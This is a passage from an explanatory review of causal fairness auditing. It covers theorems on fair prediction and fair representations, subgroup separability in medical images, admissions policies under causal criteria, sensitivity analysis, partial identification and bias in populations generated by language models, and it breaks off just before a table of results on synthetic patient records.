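Men and women both average 47.5 percent. But at the same age and job status, the lender's records favoured men by 5.0 points, whereas this model puts them 11.6 points below women. This new direct effect exactly offsets men's advantages of 8.0 points from jobs and 3.6 from age, neither of which has changed. The model keeps those effects because age and job improve its predictions within each group, so subtracting a fixed amount from every man's prediction closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy.

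Plečko and Bareinboim's Fair Prediction Theorem shows that this is the normal case for linear models that follow the standard fairness template and have random coefficients between −1 and 1. For each model, they take the linear predictor with the smallest squared error among those with no raw gap. The probability that its direct, indirect and spurious effects are all zero is zero. The effects could still be tiny, so they also prove that there is some margin around zero within which all three fall at most a quarter of the time, but they don't give its size. The proof covers only linear models, but in the COMPAS test described earlier, three corrected models each kept at least one nonzero effect, which suggests that the problem extends beyond them.

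Plečko and Bareinboim propose constraining each effect separately during training, except those the auditor accepts. Under the standard fairness template, the constraints guarantee that the chosen effects disappear, but they can also leave the model little information to predict with. If a lender forbids all three effects in the loan file, the only linear model that meets the constraints gives every applicant the same prediction, 47.5 percent. If the lender forbids only the direct effect, the model can still give age and job their full weight.

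### Removing group information from images

Image models can often infer race and sex from pixels, even though the data has no column for either that a developer could constrain. Fair representation learning tries to prevent this. A neural network condenses an image into a set of numbers, called its representation, and predicts from those numbers. The method trains the network to make the representation statistically independent of the person's race or sex.

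Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a limit on what this can achieve. They call a fair representation effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept. They call it harmless if, on the test data, it holds as much information about the label as the whole image does. Jones and Glocker give a shorter version of the argument, which uses the earlier division of a scan into disease features and group features:

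1. Ordinary training keeps group features only if they help to predict the label. If there was group information to remove, the group features must have been useful in the training data.
2. A fair representation can use only the disease features. It loses nothing on the test data only if the group features are useless there.
3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, the group features cannot be useful in one and useless in the other. The representation therefore cannot be both effective and harmless.

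The first step assumes an ideal learner with unlimited data, so a real network may behave slightly differently. The result still explains why several large comparisons found no consistent benefit from these methods. Researchers had usually tested them on a held-out part of the same dataset, where the best possible outcome was no loss in performance.

"Harmless" here means harmless to accuracy on the test labels, which may be wrong. In the earlier example of X-rays labelled from English and Spanish reports, the language group helps a model predict the faulty labels. Removing that information lowers the model's score on similar records but could still improve its diagnoses. This is consistent with the theorem, because correct labels would follow a different distribution. The theorem is also irrelevant to a developer who wants equal rates and will accept lower accuracy to get them.

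### When a model can recognise the group

How much harm faulty labels do depends on how easily a model can tell the groups apart, which Jones and Glocker call subgroup separability. The reason lies in a basic identity of probability:

P(label | image) = Σ_x P(label | image, x) × P(x | image)

If the image reveals the group, the last term is close to 1 for the person's own group and close to 0 for the others, so the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the model applies an average of the rules to everyone.

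Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain kind of scan have a disease, but a quarter of the sick people in one group are labelled "healthy". Only 45 percent of that group's scans of this kind then have a "disease" label. A model that recognises the group predicts 45 percent, so a clinic that follows up anything above 50 percent would miss these patients. A model that cannot tell this group from an equally large, correctly labelled group predicts 52.5 percent for both. The correct labels raise the prediction above the clinic's threshold, so it follows up patients in both groups.

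Jones and Glocker tested this on eleven pairs of a dataset and a protected attribute. They first trained models to predict the group from the image and scored them by AUC, the same measure as the ranking accuracy in the DECAF tests (0.5 is guessing):

| Images | Sex | Age (under 60 or not) | Race or skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye scans (PAPILA) | 0.64 | 0.81 | |
| Skin photographs (HAM10000) | 0.72 | 0.80 | |
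| Skin photographs (Fitzpatrick17k) | | | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

They then changed the labels of 25 percent of the sick people in one group to "healthy". For each pair, they trained ten disease models on the faulty labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all twenty against the original labels. In the five pairs with an AUC below 0.9, the faulty labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as its members became easier to recognise, while the other group was mostly unaffected. The exception was sex in the MIMIC X-rays, where the correctly labelled group also lost accuracy. Jones and Glocker think the model had learned two separate rules and so had fewer examples for each.

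The pattern fits the theory, but 0.9 is not a safe threshold for other datasets. All six pairs above it are chest X-rays and all five below it are not, so some other difference between the kinds of image could contribute to the pattern. The eye-scan results also varied the most between training runs in the group-prediction test, and noisy results make a real loss harder to detect.

An auditor can easily run the first half of the experiment by training a model to predict the group before looking at any fairness metric. A high score means that label errors in one group can lead to worse care for that group. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023), which first reported the experiment, warns that group fairness metrics may be inappropriate when the score is low. If both groups share the damage, comparing them may not reveal it.

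### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Predictions usually feed into decisions, and a rule that sounds fair can lead to decisions that nobody wants. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, examine this with an invented college that has a fixed number of places and 100,000 applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test scores. Its stakeholders all want more graduates, but differ in how much, if at all, they also value admitting students from a disadvantaged group.

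The researchers computed the best admissions policy under each of several causal criteria. Some, such as counterfactual fairness, limit the effect of race on the decision. Others depend on what would happen after admission. Counterfactual equalised odds, for example, requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same share of each group among those who would not. Under every criterion they tried, every stakeholder would prefer another policy with the same number of places, because it would have produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

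They prove that this happens for almost every possible population, under most of the criteria. Under equalised odds, for example, a policy that cannot be improved for everyone must admit the applicants most likely to graduate within each group, so it consists of one cut-off per group. Equalised odds requires the college to admit equal shares of each group's future graduates, which ties the two cut-offs together, and the number of places then fixes them both. It also requires equal shares among those who would not graduate, which could then come about only by coincidence. The same argument works for the ordinary, non-causal version of equalised odds, so the weakness is not limited to causal criteria. The theorem does not cover the least demanding criterion they studied, which concerns only rejected applicants, but that criterion fails in some common cases, including the invented college.

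Counterfactual fairness does worst in this example because it forces the college to admit applicants by lottery. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90 percent chance. Under the rule, this must equal the average chance over all the test scores she might have had as a member of the other group. Since nobody's chance is above 90 percent, each of those scores must also carry a 90 percent chance. If every score was possible for her, everyone in the other group has a 90 percent chance. Applying the rule to the rest of her own group gives them a 90 percent chance too. If the college also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

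The lottery result depends on how race changes scores. If race shifts everyone's score by the same amount, the college can set cut-offs that differ by that amount and satisfy the rule without a lottery. Kusner and colleagues' level 3 model assumes such a shift. Nilforoshan and colleagues think constant shifts are rare in practice, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. Counterfactual fairness can therefore yield either a useful ranking or a lottery, depending on an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

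"Every stakeholder" also excludes anyone who objects on principle to different cut-offs for different races. The better policies generally use such cut-offs, which the law may forbid. The theorem does not give the number of graduates or places lost under a causal criterion. The loss was large for the lottery but could be small elsewhere.

Silva's note does not mention this theorem, but it does respond to criticism of this kind. Counterfactual fairness restricts predictions, and a college can combine fair predictions with other aims when it makes decisions, for example by reserving some places for students from poor backgrounds. In Silva's view, anyone who expects the criterion alone to settle such trade-offs has "seriously misunderstood it". Silva admits that the original paper sometimes used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably, and Nilforoshan and colleagues say they followed earlier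 work in applying the criteria to decisions. The reply defends the criterion as one part of a policy, but it also concedes Nilforoshan and colleagues' practical point, because a college that adjusts its final decisions by group may no longer satisfy counterfactual fairness in those decisions.

Silva considers a different objection more fundamental. A college that uses a fair prediction may credit a student for obstacles she overcame before college, but she may still face the same obstacles afterwards, and if she drops out, she bears the consequences. Silva argues that institutions should share the risk, for instance through public funds that back loans to disadvantaged applicants or an easy transfer to a more suitable course. Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead have the college state how much it values graduation and diversity and choose the policy with the best expected results. The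 college would need to estimate how each applicant would fare if admitted, and its stakeholders would have to agree on how much to value diversity.

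## Checking whether a finding survives an incorrect graph

Every measurement, repair and constraint in a causal audit depends on the graph, and no dataset can prove that the graph is right. But an auditor can find out how wrong the graph would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Two explanations for the same records

Suppose a firm's records show each worker's sex (X, with 1 for men), whether they attended a management course (W) and whether the firm promoted them (Y). In Model A, men are more likely to attend, and attending leads to promotion:

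P(W = 1) = 0.3 + 0.4X

P(Y = 1) = 0.2 + 0.5W

In Model B, a manager privately gives each worker a score U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, where lower is better. Women meet the manager's standard if they score below 0.3, and men if they score below 0.7. The manager sends everyone who meets the standard on the course, and nobody else. The firm then promotes 70 percent of those who met the standard and 20 percent of the rest, without considering whether they took the course.

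Both models produce the same records:

| | Attended the course | Promotion rate, attended | Promotion rate, did not attend | Promotion rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 70% | 20% | 35% |
| Men | 70% | 70% | 20% | 55% |

The raw gap is 20 points. It is entirely indirect in Model A, where sex affects promotion only through the course, and entirely direct in Model B, where the course has no effect on promotion. An auditor who applied the usual formulas to these records would report a direct effect of zero in both cases, and collecting more records would not correct the error under Model B.

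If the firm gave women as many course places as men, women's promotion rate would rise to 55 percent under Model A but stay at 35 percent under Model B, so this repair would help only if Model A is right. The firm could test that by allocating some places by lottery, but most auditors have only past records.

In Model B, the course is a collider (sex → course ← score → promotion), and holding it fixed creates an association that exactly cancels the direct effect. Discovery algorithms that assume faithfulness rule out such cancellations. But this one could easily happen in a real firm, because it requires no numerical coincidence. It arises because one hidden judgement decides both who attends the course and who has a good chance of promotion.

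### Three graphs of the Adult dataset

Real data can also leave the graph open. Zanna and colleagues ran three discovery algorithms on the same columns of the Adult dataset and looked for directed paths from race, sex, age and marital status to salary:

| Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| PC | A direct path from sex, and indirect paths through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and working hours |
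| GES | A direct path from sex, but no path from race |
| FCI | A fully directed path from marital status only |

GES found no path from race to salary among these columns, which do not include discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education. This does not show that race has no effect on salary, though an auditor who had run only GES might have reported that. The FCI graph leaves the paths from race, sex and age unresolved rather than ruling them out. No path from any of the four attributes was fully directed in all three graphs.

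The three graphs do not deserve equal weight, as Zanna and colleagues acknowledge. FCI leaves more arrows undecided partly because it allows for hidden common causes, which the other two methods assume are absent. The disagreement is a reason to examine the assumptions rather than average the results.

### Comparing plausible graphs

When experts disagree about one arrow, the auditor can run the audit under both versions of the graph. In the stylised university example, treating department as a confounder instead of a mediator changed the total effect from 14 points to zero, so an auditor who reports the total effect should defend that choice.

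With many uncertain arrows, an algorithm can generate the alternatives. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, propose a procedure for auditing a trained model:

1. Draw many random samples from the training data, with replacement, and run a discovery algorithm on each. The auditor can forbid arrows or specify which variables come first.
2. List every graph that fits each result, including all the ways of directing its undirected edges.
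3. Fit equations to each graph and use them to work out what each person's features would have been in the other group.
4. Give these altered records to the model and count how many predictions change.

The output is a range of switch rates across graphs. A switch rate is, for example, the share of people with a negative prediction who would have received a positive one in the other group. Valério and colleagues tested the procedure on synthetic data with one protected attribute and two features. For one of their classifiers, the results were:

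| What the auditor specified | Average switch rate | 95% range across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 0–68% |
| The attribute comes before both features | 60% | 50–71% |
| The attribute does not affect the first feature | 0.3% | 0–5% |

Without outside knowledge, the range was too wide to support any conclusion. Each of the two restrictions narrowed it, but they led to opposite conclusions. The range covers only the graphs that the auditor allowed, so a mistaken restriction can produce a narrow range that is wrong.

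On the Adult data, the audit without restrictions gave weak evidence of no discrimination. After Valério and colleagues specified that age, race, sex and native country come first in the causal order, the audit found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. The graphs differed more from one another after this change, with the disagreement score rising from 0.50 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 (complete agreement about every arrow) to 1 (maximum disagreement). Graphs can evidently differ in many arrows and still lead to the same audit result. However, the Adult test used only ten resamples, and the paper reports 29 distinct discovery results from them, which is impossible.

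The procedure also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. It would therefore never consider Model B, whatever the number of resamples.

### Testing the independences a graph implies

Auditors who check a draft graph against the data face a difficult decision about how many failed independence tests to tolerate. If an auditor tests 40 independences at the 5 percent level, about two will fail by chance even if the graph is correct. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) warns that graphs drawn by experts can fail surprisingly often on real data, partly because of hidden confounders and partly because the tests raise false alarms.

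Its solution is to compare the experts' graph with versions in which the variable names have been shuffled among the positions. Suppose the experts' graph fails 6 of the 40 tests. If only one shuffled graph in a hundred fails six or fewer, the experts' graph probably captures much of the real structure, and the auditor can look into the six failures one by one. If 30 in a hundred do as well, the experts' graph is hardly better than guesswork.

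Passing a test supports a causal graph less strongly than failing it counts against the graph. Model A implies that sex and promotion are independent among people with the same course attendance. The firm's records pass a test of that independence perfectly, but Model B could also have produced them.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Data cannot rule out a hidden common cause, so the auditor can assume one of a given strength, recompute the result, and increase the strength until the conclusion changes. Someone who knows the field then judges whether a cause that strong is plausible. This approach, called sensitivity analysis, goes back at least to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

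In the promotion example, suppose some branches of the firm work as in Model A and the rest as in Model B, with the same mix of men and women in each. The records would look the same as before, and the direct effect would be 20 points multiplied by the share of workers in Model B branches. To report a direct effect below 5 points, the auditor would have to argue that less than a quarter of the workforce is in these branches, where a manager's private judgement decides both the course and the promotion.

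Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied sensitivity analysis to the law school example from the paper that introduced counterfactual fairness. They built a fair predictor from the parts of students' earlier grades and test scores that race did not explain, assuming that the two parts were uncorrelated. They then assumed instead that a hidden cause made them correlated, refitted the equations, and worked out what each student's record would have been with a different race. They measured unfairness as the average squared change in the prediction.

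Unfairness had risen noticeably once the correlation reached 0.1, stayed roughly level up to 0.9, and then rose again. At every correlation tested, it stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. A test on a survey of British health service staff, with three features instead of two, showed a similar pattern.

These results are less reassuring than they look. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first rise comes from a slight misfit in the model and the last from numerical instability, so the hidden cause may not explain either. They also scored the ordinary predictors differently, by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's on the students' real records, so the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

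The method considers hidden causes shared by the features, but not those shared by the features and the protected attribute. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows the protected attribute to share hidden causes with the outcome, the mediators or the confounders. It gives upper and lower limits for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The parameter Γ limits how strong the hidden causes can be, and Γ = 1 means there are none. When people with the same confounder values are split equally between the two groups, Γ = 2 allows any hidden circumstance to be up to a third more or less common in one group than among all those people.

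Schröder and colleagues also train a model to keep the worst-case effects small. In synthetic data with a hidden cause of both the protected attribute and the outcome, they compared three models:

| Model | Limits on the direct effect |
|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Fairness constraint that ignores hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Fairness constraint on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 |

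The advantage is clear over the unconstrained model but less certain over the model with the simpler constraint, because that model's limits varied by about 0.05 between training runs, which is as large as the limits themselves.

In another test, the researchers predicted prison sentences for drug offenders. The unconstrained model tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the worst-case model predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the test shows that the method changes predictions but not that the new ones are fair. The method also does not account for a hidden cause shared by a mediator and the outcome, which Model B contains and Kruskal suspected at Berkeley.

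### When labels are wrong or people are missing

An auditor can vary the strength of other faults in the same way. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) covers wrong labels, people missing from the data, and decisions by the organisation that change the outcome. For instance, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes that group more likely to default. For each fault, the auditor draws a graph of how it arises and sets its maximum size. A program then finds the worst value a fairness metric could take across all the causal models that fit the data.

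Fawkes and colleagues took a model trained to satisfy equalised odds on the Adult dataset and allowed up to 5 percent of the labels to be wrong and up to 5 percent of the population to be missing. In the worst case, the equalised-odds gap reached its maximum possible value. This is probably partly because high-earning women make up only about 4 percent of the dataset, so errors in 5 percent of the labels could affect all of them. Real errors are unlikely to be distributed this badly, but an auditor who wants to rely on the measured gap still needs some evidence about where the errors are.

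Across 14 datasets, demographic parity was the most robust metric. It compares predictions without using the labels, so wrong labels cannot change it. Its robustness is therefore not evidence that it measures fairness better than the other metrics.

Fawkes and colleagues also show how an extra assumption can create false confidence. In one graph for the COMPAS data, an arrow allowed a defendant's other characteristics to affect whether the police recorded a new offence. Removing the arrow, which assumes there is no such effect, narrowed the limits on two error rates and fixed a third, the false negative rate, at a single value. But the effect probably exists, because police do not watch all neighbourhoods equally. The researchers therefore recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding others one at a time to see which drives the result.

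### Reporting a range instead of a number

If the graph does not determine an effect, the auditor can report every value that fits the data, which is called partial identification. To measure the direct effect in the promotion example, the auditor needs to know how often the firm would promote women if it treated them as men but their course attendance stayed the same. With no limit on hidden causes, any rate from 0 to 100 percent fits the records. The women's actual rate is 35 percent, so the direct effect could be anywhere from −35 to +65 percentage points.

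The most extreme models that fit the data are far-fetched. In them, every worker's attendance would have been the opposite if their sex had been different, so the auditor can't learn from the records how the firm would treat a man with a given woman's attendance. If the auditor makes the defensible assumption that being a man never keeps anyone off the course, the range shrinks to between −20 and +41 points, which still includes zero.

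Exact limits are harder to calculate for larger graphs. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use the fact that when all the recorded variables are categorical, a hidden cause needs only a limited number of values to reproduce any possible pattern. With four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 17 values are enough. Their program repeatedly samples models that fit both the data and the graph, calculates the effect in each and reports the middle 95 percent of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 records, these ranges contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

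They then examined which COMPAS defendants received a risk score above 5 out of 10:

| Effect | Range |
|---|---|
| Spurious effect of race (African-American defendants compared with all others) | 23.5 to 27.7 points |
| Direct effect of age (treating defendants over 30 as if they were under 30) | 3.3 to 45.1 points |

Rho and colleagues kept only one graph for each attribute, and the range for race is narrow because its graph has no arrow from race to prior offences, the charge or the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious effect must equal the whole raw gap of 25.4 points. The remaining width comes from the limited number of defendants, not from doubt about hidden causes. An auditor who thought that policing gave Black defendants longer records would add an arrow from race to prior offences, and some of the 25.4 points could then become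 an indirect effect.

The graph for age does include a direct arrow, and hidden causes make the range so wide that it shows the direction of the effect but little about its size. A 95 percent range also depends on how often the program samples each kind of model. When several models fit the data equally well, some of them will fall outside the range. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

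### Whether a few records decide the result

Even when the graph is correct, a finding can be fragile if it depends on a handful of records. *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs* (Gabbay, Guan et al., 2025) presents SubCure, a program that looks for the smallest set of records whose removal would move an effect into a range the user chooses. SubCure estimates how much each record influences the effect and deletes the most influential ones, updating its estimates as it deletes records.

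| Effect | Original estimate | Records removed | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a home on credit risk | 0.13 | 42 of 1,000 | 0.006 |
| Being the heavier twin on death in the first year | −0.016 | 270 of 23,968 | −0.0009 |
| Higher education on software workers' salaries | $13,236 | 67 of 47,702 | $8,269 |
| Not having a disability on yearly wages | $8,774 | 8,400 of 1,188,308 | $11,512 |

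These numbers are less alarming than they can sound, because a small set like this nearly always exists. In an invented sample, 74 percent of 700 homeowners and 61 percent of 300 other people have good credit. Deleting 53 of the non-homeowners with bad credit would close the 13-point gap. SubCure's 42 records are therefore roughly the number to expect given the size of the effect, and deleting 42 at random would hardly change the result. The program also doesn't always find the smallest set. For the twins, an existing method needed only 180 deletions.

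SubCure is more useful for showing an auditor which records to inspect. In the disability example, many of the 8,400 people worked in low-wage service jobs where disability is common. The auditor could check whether the survey covers such workers properly before reporting the wage gap.

The program can also search for whole subgroups to remove. Raviv, Hechler and colleagues (2026) describe an interactive version in *SubCure*. They report that raising the wage gap to the target range required removing a subgroup containing 11.9 percent of the data, while a comparable reduction required removing nearly 74 percent. They conclude that the estimate is much more stable against decreases than increases. This asymmetry holds for subgroups but not for individual records, since Gabbay and colleagues achieved a similar reduction by deleting 7,200 individual records, fewer than the increase required.

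SubCure takes the list of confounders as given, so an effect could survive the removal of thousands of records and still be wrong because the graph left out a common cause.

### Recording what remains uncertain

After these checks, an auditor may have several graphs, a range for each effect and a list of assumptions that nobody can test. These details tend to disappear when a manager or regulator asks for a summary. The Causal Card that Zanna and colleagues propose is a form that stays with the finding. It has six parts:

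- the decision, the people it affects and the exact claim about fairness
- the graph or graphs, and whether they came from experts, an algorithm or both
- the assumptions and missing variables that could change the conclusion
- whether the finding holds across the alternatives, and which choices make the difference
- a status for the claim: stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved
- what the organisation decided to do as a result

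Each claim has its own status, since the same graph can give good support for one path and none for another. The organisation's decision doesn't affect that status. A company might reasonably suspend a hiring tool because of an unresolved risk of discrimination, but suspending it adds no evidence that the tool discriminates.

Zanna and colleagues filled in a card for their three Adult graphs. They listed the status as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" and advised against using any single algorithm's output to claim that a discriminatory path does or does not exist.

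A card can also list assumptions that are hard to draw as arrows. Binkyte and colleagues discuss the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This fails if new employees favour applicants who share their politics, because each hire then changes the next applicant's chances. Another assumption is that the protected attribute has a consistent effect. If an employer discriminates only against women it considers not feminine enough, or only against those it considers too feminine, a single figure for the effect of sex would be misleading.

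Nobody has yet tested whether Causal Cards work. Zanna and colleagues did not study how auditors, managers or the people affected would understand them, how much detail they should contain, or whether they stop uncertainty from being lost in a summary. The Adult card is an illustration based on a public dataset, and the exercise behind it did not calculate a full causal fairness measure.

The cards also include no general rule for deciding which graphs are plausible enough to compare. An organisation could leave out graphs that contradict a finding to make it look "stable", or add weak alternatives to make it look unresolved and postpone a repair. The organisation is supposed to explain its choice of graphs on the card, so an outside reviewer can challenge its reasons if allowed to see the card.

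## Auditing language models and the data they generate

The audits so far used a table of records, and the model predicted one of its columns. A language model learns from text, which has no columns to use as variables in a causal graph. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, built a pipeline that finds demographic groups in web text and labels the tone towards each. This gives the text something like two columns, group and tone, but a causal graph also needs mediators, confounders and outcomes.

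A language model can generate every variable in the causal graph. When it generates loan applicants, it produces their ages and jobs as well as the approval decisions, whereas a lender's model takes ages and jobs from real applicants and outputs only the decision. The language model therefore has an implicit equation, or mechanism, for each variable, and the audit compares these mechanisms with those of a real population.

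Language models' answers about a population can differ widely from real data. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to questions about the US population, such as whether people of a given age have ever used marijuana, with ten national datasets. A score of 0 meant no better than treating all answers as equally likely, and 100 meant indistinguishable from the real data. On the simpler questions, the best open-weight model (a model anyone can download) averaged 41 when it had to state a probability and 22 when it had to answer the question itself. On harder questions, which combined two to five characteristics, always giving the national average would have scored 46, and no model clearly beat that. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

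### Replacing one mechanism at a time

Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compares a language model with the real population by adding three switches to the standard fairness model. Each switch determines whether a set of variables takes its values from the real population or from the language model. One controls the protected attribute and the confounders, another the mediators, and the third the outcome. The auditor flips the switches one at a time, starting with the outcome, and decomposes the gap after each step.

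Suppose a language model invents loan applicants. In its stories, the lender ignores sex but gives a permanent job 50 points, instead of the 40 in the loan file. Men are 40 points more likely than women of the same age to have such a job, instead of 20, and men and women have the same mix of ages. Everything else matches the file.

| Values from the language model | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Raw gap |
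|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Approval | 0.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Approval and job | 0.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 24.0 |
| Approval, job, age and sex | 0.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |

The raw gap is only 3.4 points larger in the stories than in reality, but this net change combines a 5.0-point fall in the direct effect, a 12.0-point rise in the indirect effect and a 3.6-point fall in the spurious effect. The lender's favouritism is absent from the stories, and the advantage that men get from their jobs is more than twice as large.

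In the table, the job mechanism accounts for 10 of the 12 extra indirect points. It would have accounted for only 8 if the auditor had replaced it before the approval mechanism. Plečko's order has a practical advantage, because a language model can easily complete a real person's record. To put invented people through the real world's mechanisms, the auditor would first have to estimate those mechanisms from limited data.

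The auditor cannot read the model's mechanisms directly, so Plečko sampled them through stories. The survey on drug use, for example, involved four steps:

1. Draw 8,192 people from the survey, weighted to represent US adults.
2. Give the model each person's real age, sex, race, education and income, and ask for a short story that also mentions whether the person uses marijuana monthly.
3. Repeat with only age, sex and race, so that the model also invents education and income. Then repeat with no personal details at all.
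4. Have a second language model read each story and pick a category for every invented variable.

A human checked 140 of the second model's readings and agreed with about 96 percent of those where the story was clear. The check covered only one of the study's three surveys.

Each stage corresponds to a different use of a language model. A tool that assesses real people's records generates only the outcome, one that fills in partial profiles also generates the mediators, and one that writes a whole synthetic dataset generates every variable.

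### How ten models changed the real effects

Plečko tested ten open-weight models from six families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In the real data, the effects were as follows, in percentage points with 95 percent confidence intervals. A positive figure means that the outcome is more common among Black or Hispanic respondents than white ones, or among women than men:

| Outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
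|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use, by race | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Diabetes, by race | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Income below $50,000, by sex | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

With nine real effects and three stages, each model had 27 effects to compare with reality. Depending on the model, 15 to 44 percent were larger than the real effect, 30 to 59 percent were smaller, and 7 to 44 percent had the opposite sign. (The paper describes these as shares of the effects that disadvantage the protected group, but the percentages only work out as fractions of all 27.)

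The reversals are less dramatic than they sound. Three of the nine real effects are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a model could "reverse" them by chance. Some individual reversals are clear, however:

| | Real data | Model supplies outcome | Also mediators | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, marijuana, direct | −3.8 ± 1.8 | −1.8 ± 2.7 | 4.3 ± 2.9 | −1.0 ± 8.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, diabetes, indirect | 2.7 ± 1.3 | 3.2 ± 1.3 | −0.1 ± 1.8 | −6.3 ± 1.5 |

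When Gemma generated people's education and income as well as their marijuana use, its Black and Hispanic people used marijuana more than comparable white people, whereas the survey showed the opposite. Plečko warns that such a stereotype could carry over into risk scoring. But a model that scores real records would generate only the outcome, and the reversal did not appear when Gemma did only that. The risk is greater when a model also fills in missing parts of a person's profile.

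Qwen's outcome mechanism left the indirect effect on diabetes almost unchanged. The reversal came from the people Qwen generated, through its distributions of education, income, weight and exercise, and then of race, age and sex.

Models from the same family were no more alike than models from different families. Llama 3 8B was closest to Ministral 3 8B, which comes from a different developer, and the two Gemma models were further apart than many unrelated pairs. The test covered so few families that it could have missed a real similarity, but an auditor should not clear one model based on the results of another model in its family.

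### Generating stories with chosen effects removed

A model that matched the population perfectly would also reproduce its disparities. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* aims to remove only the effects a user objects to. In the paper's example, an analyst needs invented applicants to test an employment service. She wants sex to have no direct effect on employment or salary, but accepts its influence through education.

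The system fits a statistical model to survey data and takes a causal graph from either an existing collection or a language model. The user chooses which effects to remove. The system then adjusts the survey data in causal order. For instance, if a woman's salary is at the 70th percentile for women like her, the system can move it to the 70th percentile for comparable men. Finally, it draws a complete set of attributes from the adjusted population and writes them into the prompt as fixed facts, so the language model only turns them into a story.

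Drawing the values outside the language model makes a large difference. Before removing any effects, the researchers measured how far the raw gaps in the stories were from the real ones, averaged over final outcomes such as diabetes and salary. The errors in percentage points were:

| Language model | Plain prompt | Prompt asks for reasoning | Prompt gives real probabilities | Values drawn outside the model |
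|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.3 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3-8B | 4.1 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.7 |

Llama did worse when the prompt contained the correct probabilities than when it contained none. If a prompt states that 40 percent of a group should be male, a model will not necessarily write 40 percent of its stories about men.

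Removing the direct, indirect and spurious effects reduced the average gap in final outcomes from 6.6 to 0.5 points. Each effect was then 0.4 points or less, so the small gap did not come from large effects cancelling out. The four language models gave very similar results, as expected, since none of them sets the values. In a synthetic population where education was an accepted path, the salary gap fell from 9.3 to 4.2 points. The evaluation could not separate the accepted part of the remaining gap from any unfair effect the system had missed.

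The system also handles requests that run against the causal order, such as filling in the sex of a 40-year-old graduate who earns $52,000. With all effects of sex removed, the answer depends on age but not on education or salary. Partial profiles are harder because a real woman's education already reflects any effect of her sex. If the user supplies it, the system must either leave that effect in place or overwrite the user's entry.

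The experiments took 2,000 GPU hours, but a user can save and reuse the fitted population model. Finding suitable population data and justifying the graph are more lasting burdens. In the test of graphs proposed by language models, ChatGPT 6 Astra matched the reference graph exactly in 85 percent of attempts, Gemma 4-31B in 60 percent and Llama 3-8B in 12 percent. Some of Astra's mismatches were defensible, such as putting type of employer before working hours when the reference had the opposite order.

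Removing effects from the listed variables does not remove stereotypes from the rest of the text. One sample story, written after the system had removed all effects on salary, describes Martha, a part-time library assistant who enjoys gardening and earns less than $25,000. The guarantee applies to the set of stories as a whole, so her low salary is not evidence of failure. But the language model added her occupation and hobby, and the audit did not measure them.

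### Synthetic patient records

*FAIRCAUSESYN* (Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) uses a language model to write tabular health records. It puts selected real records in a prompt, tests the output for fairness and similarity to the real data, and revises the prompt until the output passes, whereas DECAF deletes arrows from an explicit graph. The real data covered 299 heart-failure patients, with sex as the protected attribute, age as the confounder, clinical measurements as mediators and survival as the outcome.

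The results below are in percentage points with standard deviations. The indirect and spurious signs are reversed from the paper's so that the parts add up to the raw gap, apart from rounding:

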